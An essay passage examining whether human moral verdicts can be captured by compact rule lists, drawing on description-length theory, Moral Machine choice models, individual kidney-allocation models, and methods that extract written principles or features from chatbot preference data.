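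The answer also depends on how much data there is. With 1,000 cases, the 46 extra rules would still take 2,760 bits to encode but would save only about 290. With 100,000 cases, they would save about 29,000. So for the same network, a researcher should treat most of B's tail as a list of oddities if the data set is the small one and as a set of rules if it is the large one.

The length of a rule's description depends on the encoding. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020), a survey, notes that several methods assign the same length to every element, so the description length is just a count. A curve with rule count on its horizontal axis also treats all rules as equally long, so Craven's warning about counting the questions in TREPAN's trees applies to it.

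### Allowing any rule that a computer could follow

Kolmogorov complexity largely removes the dependence on a chosen rule language by allowing any computer program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then stops. Grünwald gives three examples, each 10,000 binary digits long. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern, and compresses to roughly 7,200 bits. If 0 means "wrong" and 1 means "not wrong", the third sequence represents the verdicts of a network that labels about 80% of acts "wrong", with no rule determining the exceptions.

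Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of a sequence's shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the sequence is. The theory is hard to apply in practice because that number can be large compared with a small data set, and because no program can find the shortest description of every sequence.

A single number also fails to separate pattern from noise. Coin tosses have the highest complexity, yet they contain no pattern. Kolmogorov suggested a remedy in 1974, and Vereshchagin and Vitányi's *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* later worked it out in full. Here, a model is a set of possible verdict lists that includes the actual one. The set of all lists of 10,000 verdicts is very easy to describe, but picking out the actual list then takes another 10,000 bits. The set containing only the actual list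 leaves nothing to pick out, but it takes as many bits to describe as the list itself. Bédard and Bergeron's *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) compares this second kind of model to a map of Montreal that is Montreal itself.

The structure function h(α) covers everything in between. For each α, it takes the smallest set that contains the actual list and can be described in at most α bits. Its value is the base-2 logarithm of that set's size, which is the number of bits still needed to pick out the actual list.

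For example, suppose coin tosses decided the first 5,000 of 10,000 verdicts and the last 5,000 are all "not wrong". When α is near zero, h is 10,000. A few dozen bits are enough to describe the set of all lists whose second half is "not wrong", and h drops to 5,000. After that, the only way to improve the model is to write out the coin tosses, and each bit added to the model lowers h by exactly one bit. The total, α + h(α), therefore falls from 10,000 to about 5,000 and then stays level.

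The total levels off at the Kolmogorov complexity of the data. Vereshchagin and Vitányi call the simplest model that reaches this level the minimal sufficient statistic. It contains all the regularity in the data, and a more complex model only adds noise. In the example, it is the short statement about the second half, and for moral verdicts it would be the closest thing to the code.

Something similar happens when we plot mismatches instead of bits. In *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi added random noise to a simple picture of a cross and used an ordinary compression program to approximate the shortest description. The share of wrong pixels fell steeply up to about 250 bits and then much more slowly, reaching zero at about 3,100 bits. The model at 250 bits differed from the original, noiseless cross in only three pixels.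 Larger models matched the noisy picture better but the original cross worse. So a curve can have a compact code at its bend and a long tail after it, and someone who looked only at the tail would miss that code.

### Almost any shape can occur

A compact code need not become apparent gradually, since partial versions of it may fit the verdicts poorly. The structure function of a list of *n* verdicts must start no higher than *n* and reach zero at the list's Kolmogorov complexity. In between, it must fall by at least one bit for each extra bit of model, because we can always write out one more verdict. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that for essentially every curve that meets these conditions, some list of verdicts has a structure function that follows it closely, with an error that grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, provided that the curve is simple to describe.

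The core of the proof is a counting argument. For any chosen curve, a model counts as too good if it falls below the curve. There are only about 2^i descriptions of up to *i* bits, and each model that is too good covers a limited number of lists, so together these models cannot cover all the lists of the required length. At least one list is covered by none of them, so its structure function lies on or above the curve. The rest of the proof shows that the first such list in alphabetical order also has models nearly as good as those on the curve.

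Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, describe the most discouraging case. For example, a 3,000-bit program might reproduce 10,000 verdicts perfectly, while no description much shorter than that does better than copying out verdicts one at a time. If each rule takes 60 bits, the program is as long as fifty rules. A researcher who found the best set of forty rules would see no sign of a code and might reasonably give up, although ten more rules would account for every verdict.

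Fidelity itself can jump in the same way. The paper on noisy pictures extends the theorem, less precisely, to the share of mismatched digits, which is 100% minus fidelity. For one list, the best available fidelity jumps from about 67% to 83% near a budget of 0.08 bits per verdict. Curves can also have several steps. Bédard and Bergeron propose that repeated sharp drops in the structure function indicate structure at several levels, as when a gas has both molecules and a temperature. A plateau might therefore end once the budget is large enough for a better code.

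No shape can be ruled out in advance, but the theorem doesn't establish how often the strange ones arise. Vereshchagin and Shen show that a list drawn at random from a simple model almost always has a good simple model, so ordinary chance processes would hardly ever produce the discouraging case. They treat whether such data occur in the real world as a philosophical question, and Vitányi reports in *Meaningful Information* that Kolmogorov questioned whether they occur in nature. Anyone who proposes that morality has a code with no useful partial versions would need to explain how people came to have one.

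The theorem also concerns the best possible description of any kind, while a real search covers far fewer descriptions. Vereshchagin and Vitányi warn that their results do not transfer directly to the narrower models statisticians use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) divides information into structure and randomness for an observer with limited computing power, to bring the theory closer to practice. Under this approach, some of what counts as random for an observer with little computing power may count as structure for one with more.

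### How far a long tail should move us

No curve proves or excludes a code, so we treat the curve as evidence and ask how probable it is under each hypothesis. The illustrative numbers below start with equal probabilities for a compact code, a very long code and no code. We assume that an extraction ends in either a long tail or an early plateau.

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of a long tail | Probability after a long tail | Probability after a plateau |
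|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact code | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Very long code | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| No code | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.11 |

A compact code has a 0.3 chance of producing a long tail, because the search may fail, the rule language may lack a word, or the labels may be noisy. Each of the other two hypotheses has a 0.9 chance. The probability of each hypothesis after seeing a long tail is its starting probability times its chance of producing one, divided by the total for all three. If the starting probabilities are equal, the compact code ends up at 0.3/2.1, or about 0.14, and each of the others at 0.9/2.1, or about 0.43.

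The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.3 chance that a compact code would produce a tail. If the search is so unreliable that this chance is 0.6, the probability of a compact code falls only from 0.33 to 0.25. If the chance is 0.05, the probability falls to about 0.03. With the original 0.3, finding a tail in a second network as well would lower the probability to about 0.05 if the two tails were independent. But if both searches use a rule language that lacks the same word, the second tail was likely anyway and adds little evidence.

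Equal starting probabilities are also a choice. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) gives a rule of L bits a starting probability of 2^-L, which is one way to connect description length with Bayesian reasoning. Every additional 60-bit rule then makes a code 2^60 times less probable before anyone looks at the data. A very long code would start out far less probable than a compact one, whatever the curve looked like.

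Whatever the starting probabilities, a long tail doesn't change the odds between a very long code and no code, because the tail is equally likely under both. The equal chances in the table are hard to avoid. In experiments by Cagnetta and colleagues, networks learned along a slow power-law curve even though a finite list of rules had generated every example. A list of exceptions that stops at rule 590,000 and one that never ends can also produce curves that stay within a tenth of a percentage point of each other up to the last rule anyone could extract.

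## What have such curves shown for human moral judgments?

The closest case to a fidelity–complexity curve for moral verdicts comes from a study of driverless cars. The Moral Machine, an online game, has collected roughly forty million decisions from people in more than two hundred countries. In each dilemma, a car must kill one of two groups, and the player decides which. The groups are drawn from twenty kinds of character, including girls, doctors, criminals and dogs. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car threatened two groups of pedestrians to build a readable model of people's choices. They added principles a few at a time and stopped when the model predicted the choices about as well as a neural network did.

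They measured how accurately the readable model and the network each predict people's individual decisions, but not fidelity, which is how often the two models agree with each other.

### Two models of the same decisions

The readable model is a choice model, a standard tool in economics and psychology. It gives each group a value and assumes that people usually save the group with the higher one. In the "utilitarian" version, every kind of character has a weight, and a group's value is the sum of its members' weights. The model turns the two values into a probability:

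P(save left) = e^(value of left) / (e^(value of left) + e^(value of right))

If the left group's value is higher by 1, the model predicts that 73% of people will save it.

The "deontological" version ignores who is in the groups. It has two principles, one against making the car swerve and one against saving people who are crossing illegally. The hybrid version adds both principles, as penalties, to the character weights. All of these principles are contributory, meaning that others can outweigh them.

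The network had 42 inputs: twenty for the characters on each side, one for the side the car was heading towards and one for the crossing signal. With three hidden layers of 32 units, it contained about 3,500 weights and biases. The hybrid model used the same information but had to give each type of character, such as a girl, the same value on either side.

The choice models predicted better than the network on small samples. In an earlier version of the work, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), the network predicted better only with more than about 100,000 decisions.

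### Correcting the model against the network

The obvious way to improve a model is to look at its worst misses. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this works badly in a very large data set, because the worst misses are mostly noise. Their argument starts from a short formula:

average (data − model)² = average (truth − model)² + noise

Truth here means the underlying tendency the researcher wants to describe. The noise term stays the same no matter how good the model gets, and the noisiest dilemmas will be more extreme when there are more dilemmas.

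The largest miss in the data was for a dilemma in which a car was heading towards a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the records, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill the humans. The hybrid model had predicted 11.5%, and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 other dilemmas with the same structure, in which only 11.3% to 25.5% of people killed the humans. They attributed the result to noise. Sampling chance could hardly explain about 645 of 649 people going against such a strong tendency, so a fault in the records seems more likely. Either way, someone correcting the model against the raw data would have started by writing an exception for this dilemma.

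Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the choice model with the network's predictions, which smooth over such oddities. Many of the largest gaps now involved a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. In one example from the earlier version, a car would hit a pregnant woman crossing illegally unless it swerved and killed a cat. About 78% of people saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the choice model predicted 41%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference between a woman and a cat. To correct this, the researchers added a principle that favours humans whenever one side has only humans and the other only animals.

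With this method, the readable model can inherit the network's mistakes, and nobody will look for a principle that the network has missed. The method also relies on people to spot the patterns. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) used a language model for that step. It rewrote a simple model of human choices based on where that model predicted less accurately than a stronger one. After five rounds, the simple model predicted almost as well as the stronger one, and the best versions did slightly better. However, the choices were between consumer products, and nobody seems to have repeated this with moral cases.

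### What each addition bought

In the first round, Agrawal and colleagues added six "axes of difference", features that record how the two groups differ: humans or animals, old or young, more or fewer, male or female, fat or fit, high or low status. The second round split some of these and added others, such as pregnant women versus other humans. The third and fourth rounds added conjunctions, which combine an axis with the car's direction, the crossing signal or both.

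| Model | Features | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 2 | 0.630 | 0.631 |
| Utilitarian | 20 | 0.719 | 0.779 |
| Hybrid | 22 | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| With six axes | 28 | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| With 21 axes | 43 | 0.764 | 0.825 |
| With two-way conjunctions | 127 | 0.764 | 0.829 |
| With three-way conjunctions | 211 | 0.768 | 0.830 |
| Neural network | about 3,500 weights | 0.768 | 0.833 |

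The counts after the hybrid model come from the supplement's list of final features, assuming all 21 axes were in place by the second round. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of "save left" to a randomly chosen decision that saved the left group than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 on both measures.

Most of the rise in accuracy comes early. The network beats guessing by 26.8 percentage points, and the hybrid model's 22 features account for 25.6 of them. Adding 6 features, then 15, then 168 raises accuracy by 0.4 points each time. A long tail also begins with each gain requiring more features than the last.

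Accuracy did not change in the third round, although AUC did. Accuracy changes only when the model switches which group it favours, so most of the two-way conjunctions must have changed only how strongly it favoured a group. Agrawal and colleagues also report the Akaike information criterion, which scores a model on the probability it gave to people's actual choices, with a small penalty for each weight. If their figures are averages per decision, each feature in the third round saved roughly 2,000 bits over the whole data set, and each feature in the fourth about 500. Both savings easily exceed the 60 bits we allowed for a rule in the previous section's compression test, but with fifteen million decisions almost any real regularity would do so.

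The count of 211 is also higher than necessary. On each axis, the car can be heading for either group, and the first group can be crossing legally, illegally or without a signal. That makes six situations, which the model encodes with nine overlapping features. Six adjustments per axis would give the same predictions and reduce the total to 148.

The right vocabulary mattered more than the number of features. Agrawal and colleagues also fitted a model with 1,562 features, made by combining the original inputs in twos and threes. Its accuracy was 0.757, barely above the hybrid model's 0.756. The six axes did better with 28 features in all. "Humans on one side, animals on the other" is short in English, but expressing it takes a combination of about twenty of the original inputs. A search restricted to small combinations would have produced a curve with a very flat tail and missed the principle.

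### How much was left to find

To estimate the highest score any model could reach, Agrawal and colleagues built a table that predicts the majority answer for each dilemma. Its accuracy was 0.804 and its AUC 0.890. This overestimates the ceiling, because they tested the table on the same answers they had used to fill it in. If people are evenly split on a dilemma, for example, no model can be right more than half the time. Yet the table is right every time if only one person has answered, 75% of the time on average with three answers, and about 62% with ten. Many dilemmas in the Moral Machine have few answers, so part of the 3.6-point gap between the network and the table comes from this overestimate, though the published figures do not show how much.

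Results from a larger network suggest that there is little accuracy left to gain. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on another subset of the Moral Machine data. The transformers' accuracy stayed between 76.5% and 77.5% across four sizes. The version chosen for further study has about 104,000 parameters, roughly thirty times as many as Agrawal and colleagues' network.

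Goel and colleagues also report one true fidelity figure, which they needed for an experiment on the network's internal workings. They estimated a weight for each kind of character from the network's own choices, then added up the weights on each side. Choices based on these sums matched the network's in 92.1% of 350,000 test cases. Always giving the more common answer would have matched 77.7%, so using the weights reduces disagreement with the network by about 65%. This result is a single point on a curve, at roughly the complexity of the utilitarian model, and further rules would have to account for the remaining 7.9% of the network's verdicts.

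Among dilemmas with at least a hundred answers, the largest gap between the predictions of Agrawal and colleagues' choice model and their network was 43 percentage points in the first round, 33 in the second, 27 in the third and 28 in the fourth. For the five dilemmas with the largest gaps in the fourth round, the network predicted that around 30% of people would kill the group on the left, while the choice model predicted about 56%. The data matched the network's predictions each time. Only 159 to 359 people had answered each of these dilemmas, but that is enough to rule out chance. So the choice model was still missing some exceptions when its overall accuracy became equal to the network's. These exceptions affected too few decisions to change the average, as we would expect in a tail.

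### Testing the exceptions on new people

A long list of exceptions might reflect quirks of one data set. Agrawal and colleagues preregistered predictions about three exceptions their method had identified, then tested them on about 2,000 new participants.

- Criminals lose the protection that other humans have against animals. With the car heading for the human and no crossing signal, 68% of participants saved a criminal over a dog, while 85% saved an ordinary man. The difference was significant in all eighteen comparisons.
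- People excuse children for crossing illegally, but less so if an adult is with them. Agrawal and colleagues predicted that adding an adult to both groups would matter only when the children were crossing illegally. Ten of twelve comparisons came out as predicted.
- When there is no crossing signal, people give the benefit of the doubt to some pedestrians and not to others. If the car is heading for a woman or an athlete, they treat the case as halfway between legal and illegal crossing. If it is heading for a man or a large person, they treat it almost as if that person were crossing illegally. All eight comparisons came out as predicted.

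The second result is less secure than the count makes it look. In the Moral Machine data, people saved boys who were crossing illegally 52% of the time when an adult was with them and 64% when not. The supplement's table for the new experiment shows the opposite pattern, 71% with an adult and 64% without. Either two column headings in the table were swapped or the effect reversed.

The other two results are good evidence that at least some of the later features describe real regularities in how people judge. They also resemble what McDowell expected. The principle that humans come before animals was a correction to the hybrid model, and it soon needed an exception for criminals. But the experiments covered only three exceptions, which Agrawal and colleagues chose because they were interesting. Most of the 168 conjunctions have not been tested this way.

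### Did the design create the plateau?

Part of the readable model describes how the designers of the Moral Machine generated the dilemmas, which complicates reading these results as evidence for a compact moral code. The designers built the dilemmas from a small set of characters and two facts about the road. They also deliberately varied the six differences that Agrawal and colleagues added in the first round, although players never saw those differences labeled.

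The design also leaves out most of what makes exceptions necessary in ordinary life. No pedestrian has made a promise, is related to the player or has a history with anyone else in the scene. Everyone in a group is certain either to die or to survive. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, similarly criticizes sacrificial dilemmas in general for often reducing moral conflict to a yes-or-no answer, when framing, time pressure and institutional setting can all shift real decisions.

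But the design explains only part of the result. It limits what the rules can mention, but the characters and signals still combine into millions of different dilemmas, and players could have judged them far more irregularly than they did. The designers also did not plan the exceptions for criminals and children. The plateau therefore supports only the conclusion that, when a case contains just a few facts, a short list of weighted principles predicts the crowd's verdicts nearly as well as a network can.

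A single model of millions of players captures the crowd's average tendencies, so it can miss exceptions that only a few people make. Studies of kidney allocation avoid this by examining people one at a time. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty people about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Some counted a patient's dependents only if they were young. One treated a parent of one child and a parent of two as equal, because the suffering would be enormous in both cases. Four people changed their minds as they talked. Keswani and colleagues concluded that covering all possible moral situations might take too many rules to be feasible, but they did not try to count the rules.

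In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), most of whom were also on that team, then fitted a separate model to each person. Their models first simplify each fact, for example by turning the number of dependents into "none" or "some", and then add up the results. These models predicted an average of 90% of choices in each of two studies, which had 15 and 40 participants. Neural networks predicted 89% and 86%, and decision trees 83% and 79%. So compact rules can also fit individuals, although each patient was described by only four or five facts, and a network trained on one person's answers is a weak benchmark.

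Cousins and colleagues also simulated people whose rules they knew. One simulated person gave a patient a point for gaining more years of life than the other patient, a point for having dependents and a point for waiting more than six years, with some random variation added to the total. The best model predicted only 76% of this person's choices, and a decision tree predicted 68%. Accuracy between 70% and 80% is therefore compatible with a very short rule applied unreliably.

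### Cases written as stories

Written scenarios leave more room for exceptions. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) assembled 300 of them about six actions, including stealing, euthanasia and lying out of self-interest. In one scenario, a father steals food for his starving children. In another, a soldier takes rations from an enemy camp. About 17 people judged each scenario by answering "blame", "support" or "neutral". A program then sorted the fifty scenarios about each action into groups with similar distributions of answers, called "moral contexts". This produced four to six contexts per action. Depending on the action, the most common answer to a scenario matched the most common answer in its context for 78% to 98% of scenarios.

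This looks like an early plateau, but the program formed the contexts from the verdicts. Sorting the scenarios into three groups by their most common answer would have matched that answer every time. An ordinary clustering method with two to four groups per action did as well on average, at 90%. Morlat and colleagues prefer the larger number of contexts because it separates scenarios that 40% of people consider immoral from those that 80% do. However, a context is a rule only if we can tell from the description of a new case whether the case belongs to it.

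Morlat and colleagues had a language model propose five features for each context, such as "urgent need", and record which scenarios had them. A weighted combination of the features then predicted the verdicts on scenarios not used to set the weights. The predictions matched the majority about 60% of the time. They call this double what language models achieve alone, but the largest model they tried scored about 45%. Accuracy ranged from 89% for killing to protect someone to 31% for lying out of self-interest, which is no better than guessing among three answers. The 89% is hard to judge without knowing how often the same answer every time would have been right, since people may have supported nearly all the protective killings.

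The feature lists are not very compact. For stealing, the published example lists 25 features for 50 scenarios, and some are as narrow as "fruit from stall" or "firewood from neighbor". Such a list is not far from a table with one row per case. Morlat and colleagues did not vary the number of features, so there is no curve to show whether five good ones would have done as well. When they replaced the language model's features with ones they had assigned by hand while writing the scenarios, the match was high for euthanasia and for illegal protest, which had earlier scored between 34% and 56%. For protest, at least, much of the earlier failure came from the choice of features rather than a lack of pattern in people's verdicts.

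## What happens when the rules are principles in plain language?

The features that Morlat and colleagues assigned by hand worked well because someone had already noticed what mattered in the stories. A language model can do some of that work by reading two texts, suggesting in a sentence why a person might prefer one of them, and later applying that sentence to new texts. The rules are then written in ordinary English, so a search no longer fails just because nobody recorded the right feature.

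Most research of this kind uses preference data for chatbots instead of moral verdicts. Each item contains a prompt, two answers and a record of which one a person chose. When choosing, people care about honesty and danger, but also about length, tone and bullet points. Because the data mix moral and stylistic preferences, they are only indirect evidence about morality.

### From choices to a constitution

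In Constitutional AI, a training method, a language model judges answers against a written list of principles called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the opposite direction. They start from the choices and look for a constitution of at most *n* principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of them as possible. Their procedure has five steps:

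1. A language model sees one pair of answers and the choice, and proposes short principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this under two prompts, one of which asks for rules that pick out bad answers, because a single prompt gave too little variety.
2. A program groups similar principles into clusters.
3. It keeps one principle from each cluster, chosen at random.
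4. The language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for the first answer, the second or neither.
5. The program drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs or that don't help. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top *n*.

A language model, which we can call the reader, then receives the constitution and picks an answer from each pair. Findeis and colleagues report agreement, the share of the original choices that the reader reproduces. When the choices come from people, agreement measures accuracy rather than fidelity, but the same procedure would work on a network's verdicts.

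The fifth step restricts the curves this method can produce. Under the default settings, it excludes a principle that applies to only one pair in twenty, however accurate the principle is, so the curve lacks the tail of rules that rarely apply. If each rule in the three invented lists from earlier applied only to the cases it settled, this step would keep three rules from the halving list and two from each of the slower ones.

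### A test with three known rules

To check the procedure, Findeis and colleagues tested it on data sets made from rules they had chosen themselves. One data set had thirty pairs, ten for each of three rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. They picked these rules because neither people nor language models should lean strongly either way. The models in the study date from 2024. For this test, they used GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker of the two main models, and did six runs at each size of constitution.

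| Principles allowed | Average agreement | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.2% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 63.3% | 100% |
| 5 | 86.7% | 73.3% | 96.7% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 70.0% | 96.7% |

The gains diminish beyond five principles, so Findeis and colleagues used five in their other experiments. In the matching ablation, they removed parts of the procedure one at a time. The full procedure again reached 86.7% agreement, but without the testing and filtering steps, agreement fell to 51.7%, barely better than guessing.

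The three original rules would score 100% if applied without mistakes, so a compact code known to exist still produced a plateau at 87% to 90%. At 86.7%, four of the thirty pairs remain unexplained, and a researcher who didn't know the rules might have taken them for exceptions.

Agreement is already lost at the first principle. One perfect rule would decide ten of the thirty pairs correctly and leave twenty to chance, for an expected agreement of 67%. Even if the reader used its default choices on those twenty, which match only 38% of the labels overall, it would score about 59%. Actual agreement was 52%, so the first principle was often badly worded, badly applied or both. Current models would probably word and apply it better.

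### What the reader already knows

Findeis and colleagues also planted three rules that language models tend to follow anyway: prefer truthful answers to false ones, helpful answers to useless ones, and polite answers to impolite ones. They then reversed all the labels to make a third data set. They did the same with AlpacaEval, a collection of 648 pairs, each judged by four people. They extracted principles from 65 of the pairs and tested them on another 65. The table compares the reader's agreement with and without a constitution.

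| Choices to reproduce | Reader | No principles | With a constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, green and lemon | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 92.2% |
| The same, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% |

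In the second row, the reader reproduces every choice with no principles. A curve for these data would start at 100% with a rule count of zero, and adding principles would make it fall. A preference for truthful, helpful and polite answers still takes rules to describe, but the reader learned those rules in training, and the count excludes anything learned there. The cats data avoid this problem because the reader's own leanings don't help it predict those choices, so nearly all of the rise from 37.8% to 86.7% must come from the listed principles.

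The reversed data are less clear evidence for the list. On AlpacaEval, reversing GPT-4o's own choices matches 72.3% of the reversed labels, more than the extracted constitution does. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may put the model into an "opposite persona", so that it also reverses its choices on pairs that no principle covers. If so, the list works partly as a signal to switch roles, after which the model relies on its own reversed preferences.

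The last two rows use the same constitutions, which GPT-4o had written. They raised GPT-4o's agreement by about 40 percentage points and GPT-3.5-Turbo's by less than 4. In another test with a single constitution, GPT-4o reached 70.0%, while two Claude models of the same period reached 58.9% and 59.7%. In each comparison, every model received the same text and therefore the same number of rules.

### Thirty-two features and the missing third

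A formula can replace the reader, which keeps the reader's judgment out of the final choice. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises the text's meaning. They subtract one answer's numbers from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network describes each difference using 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair. A language model then looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and names the feature, for example "uses emojis". Finally, a formula gives each feature a weight and predicts the choice from the weighted sum.

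They compared the formula with a reward model, a three-billion-parameter language model they had trained to predict the same choices directly from the text. An eight-billion-parameter version generally did no better. The formula's average AUC was 0.672 and the reward model's was 0.766, where guessing scores 0.5. Averaged across five data sets, the formula's 32 features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over chance. Adding more features increased redundancy and improved the predictions very little. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of what the embeddings could predict.

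This looks like an early plateau at two-thirds of the possible gain. The missing third could be a long tail of exceptions that the reward model has learned and a short list leaves out. It could also be a fault of the method, if the embeddings or the formula lose something that a short rule could have expressed. We can partly separate these explanations because Movva and colleagues also fitted a weighted sum to all 1,536 numbers without reducing them to features.

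| Data set | AUC of reward model | AUC of 32 features | Share of gain, 32 features | Share of gain, full embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% | 98% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% | 78% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% | 78% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% | 81% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% | 51% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.672 | 67% | 77% |

On average, 33 percentage points are missing, and 23 of them are missing even with no limit on the number of features. Cutting 1,536 numbers down to 32 features accounts for the other 10, so most of the gap does not come from the list being short.

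The missing third may still come from exceptions. A weighted sum gives each feature one fixed weight, so it cannot express that refusing to answer is a fault when the question is harmless and a merit when it is dangerous. This is another example of the holism of reasons, though a one-sentence rule can express it. The reward model takes the prompt and the answer together as input, so it can learn such conditions. The missing third could therefore contain a few short conditional rules, many rare ones, or details that the embedding did not record. Adding conjunctions to the formula, as Agrawal and colleagues did for the Moral Machine, would help distinguish these possibilities.

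The low score on HH-RLHF suggests this worry applies in practice. Researchers at Anthropic collected that data set in two halves, one in which people chose the more helpful answer and one in which they chose the less harmful answer. Findeis and colleagues extracted a separate constitution from each half and found that neither seemed to transfer to the other half. If the same feature counts in favour of an answer in one half and against it in the other, a single weight for that feature across both halves will tend towards zero. Adding one fact, which half a pair belongs to, might then recover some of the missing 70%.

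### Morals and formatting in the same list

In the table, the features do best on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and worst on HH-RLHF. Because every data set contains both moral and stylistic preferences, this difference doesn't show that moral ones are harder to capture in a short list. On Chatbot Arena, headings and bold type raised an answer's predicted chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. On HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14. These estimates account for differences in length.

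A feature that sounds moral may not reflect a moral preference. In Community Alignment, a data set of conversations about values, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that the topic was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. One user, for example, wanted ideas for a formal outfit and got advice about thrift shops. Annotators disagreed most about whether an answer should use paragraphs or lists. A short list of features that predicts choices like these may therefore reflect preferences about layout more than moral judgment.

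In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) studied moral choices in everyday dilemmas. A language model wrote reasons for and against various actions and condensed them into ten named dimensions, including moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. It also judged which actions scored higher on each dimension. Then 450 people each made twenty choices about which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. In the group of 153 who saw only the choices, a formula with a personal weight for each dimension predicted held-out choices 8.1 percentage points better than one using ten random directions in the embedding. In a parallel study of films, the advantage was 6.8 points.

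So a short list of named considerations helped at least as much with dilemmas as with films. But random directions are a weak baseline, and twenty choices per person are far too few to reveal rare exceptions. Furlan's version of the uncodifiability thesis also requires nonmoral features, and a dimension such as "moral integrity" isn't one. The language model had to judge the morality of each action before the formula could weigh it.

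### The same principles, different verdicts

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much of a constitution's performance depends on the system that applies it. In their setup, a discoverer proposes the principles, an annotator decides which answer each principle favours, and an executor combines those votes into a choice. They kept thirty principles fixed and compared different executors, including a language-model judge that read the whole list and chose an answer, and a simple majority of the annotator's votes. The averages below cover three data sets and six language models.

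| | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreement between the two | 73.4% | 78.4% |

With the original principles, the judge and the vote disagree on 26.6% of pairs, and the judge is 3.8 points more accurate overall. Exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the judge alone must be right on 15.2% of all pairs and the vote alone on 11.4%. The judge is therefore right in 57% of disagreements. With the refined principles, the figure is 52%. The judge's unstated judgment changes many verdicts, but after refinement it barely improves their accuracy.

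The verdicts differ because a list of principles doesn't include a rule for combining them. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. An answer can be accurate, refer the user to a doctor or reduce the user's anxiety, and the best answer depends on which goal takes priority. They call the freedom to decide such cases discretion and compare it with that of judges. In two data sets about chatbot safety, they found that annotators had a great deal of discretion and often used it arbitrarily. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that a longer list can't remove the problem, since someone must still decide what takes precedence when principles conflict and what to do when none clearly applies.

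A fixed order of priority would be short to write down. Thirty principles can be ranked in about 2^108 ways, so stating one ranking takes about 108 bits, less than two of the 60-bit rules in the earlier compression example. Clifford and colleagues also tested a ranking by accuracy, in which the most accurate applicable principle decided each pair. It scored 60.1% with the original principles and 62.5% with the refined ones, both below the judge. Another ranking might do better, but the judge probably wasn't following one.

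Decision trees trained on the votes did worse still, at 58.0% and 62.3%. Clifford and colleagues point out that even a plain majority is hard to write as a tree. If 29 principles each vote for answer A or B, any path that ends in A must check at least 15 votes for A, or the unchecked votes could overturn the result. That leaves at most 14 votes unchecked, so each path covers at most 2^14 voting patterns. But A wins in 2^28 patterns, so the tree needs at least 2^14, or 16,384, paths that end in A. Anyone who insisted on if–then rules would therefore see a very long tail of them, even if the judgments simply followed the majority.

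### Accuracy as the list grows

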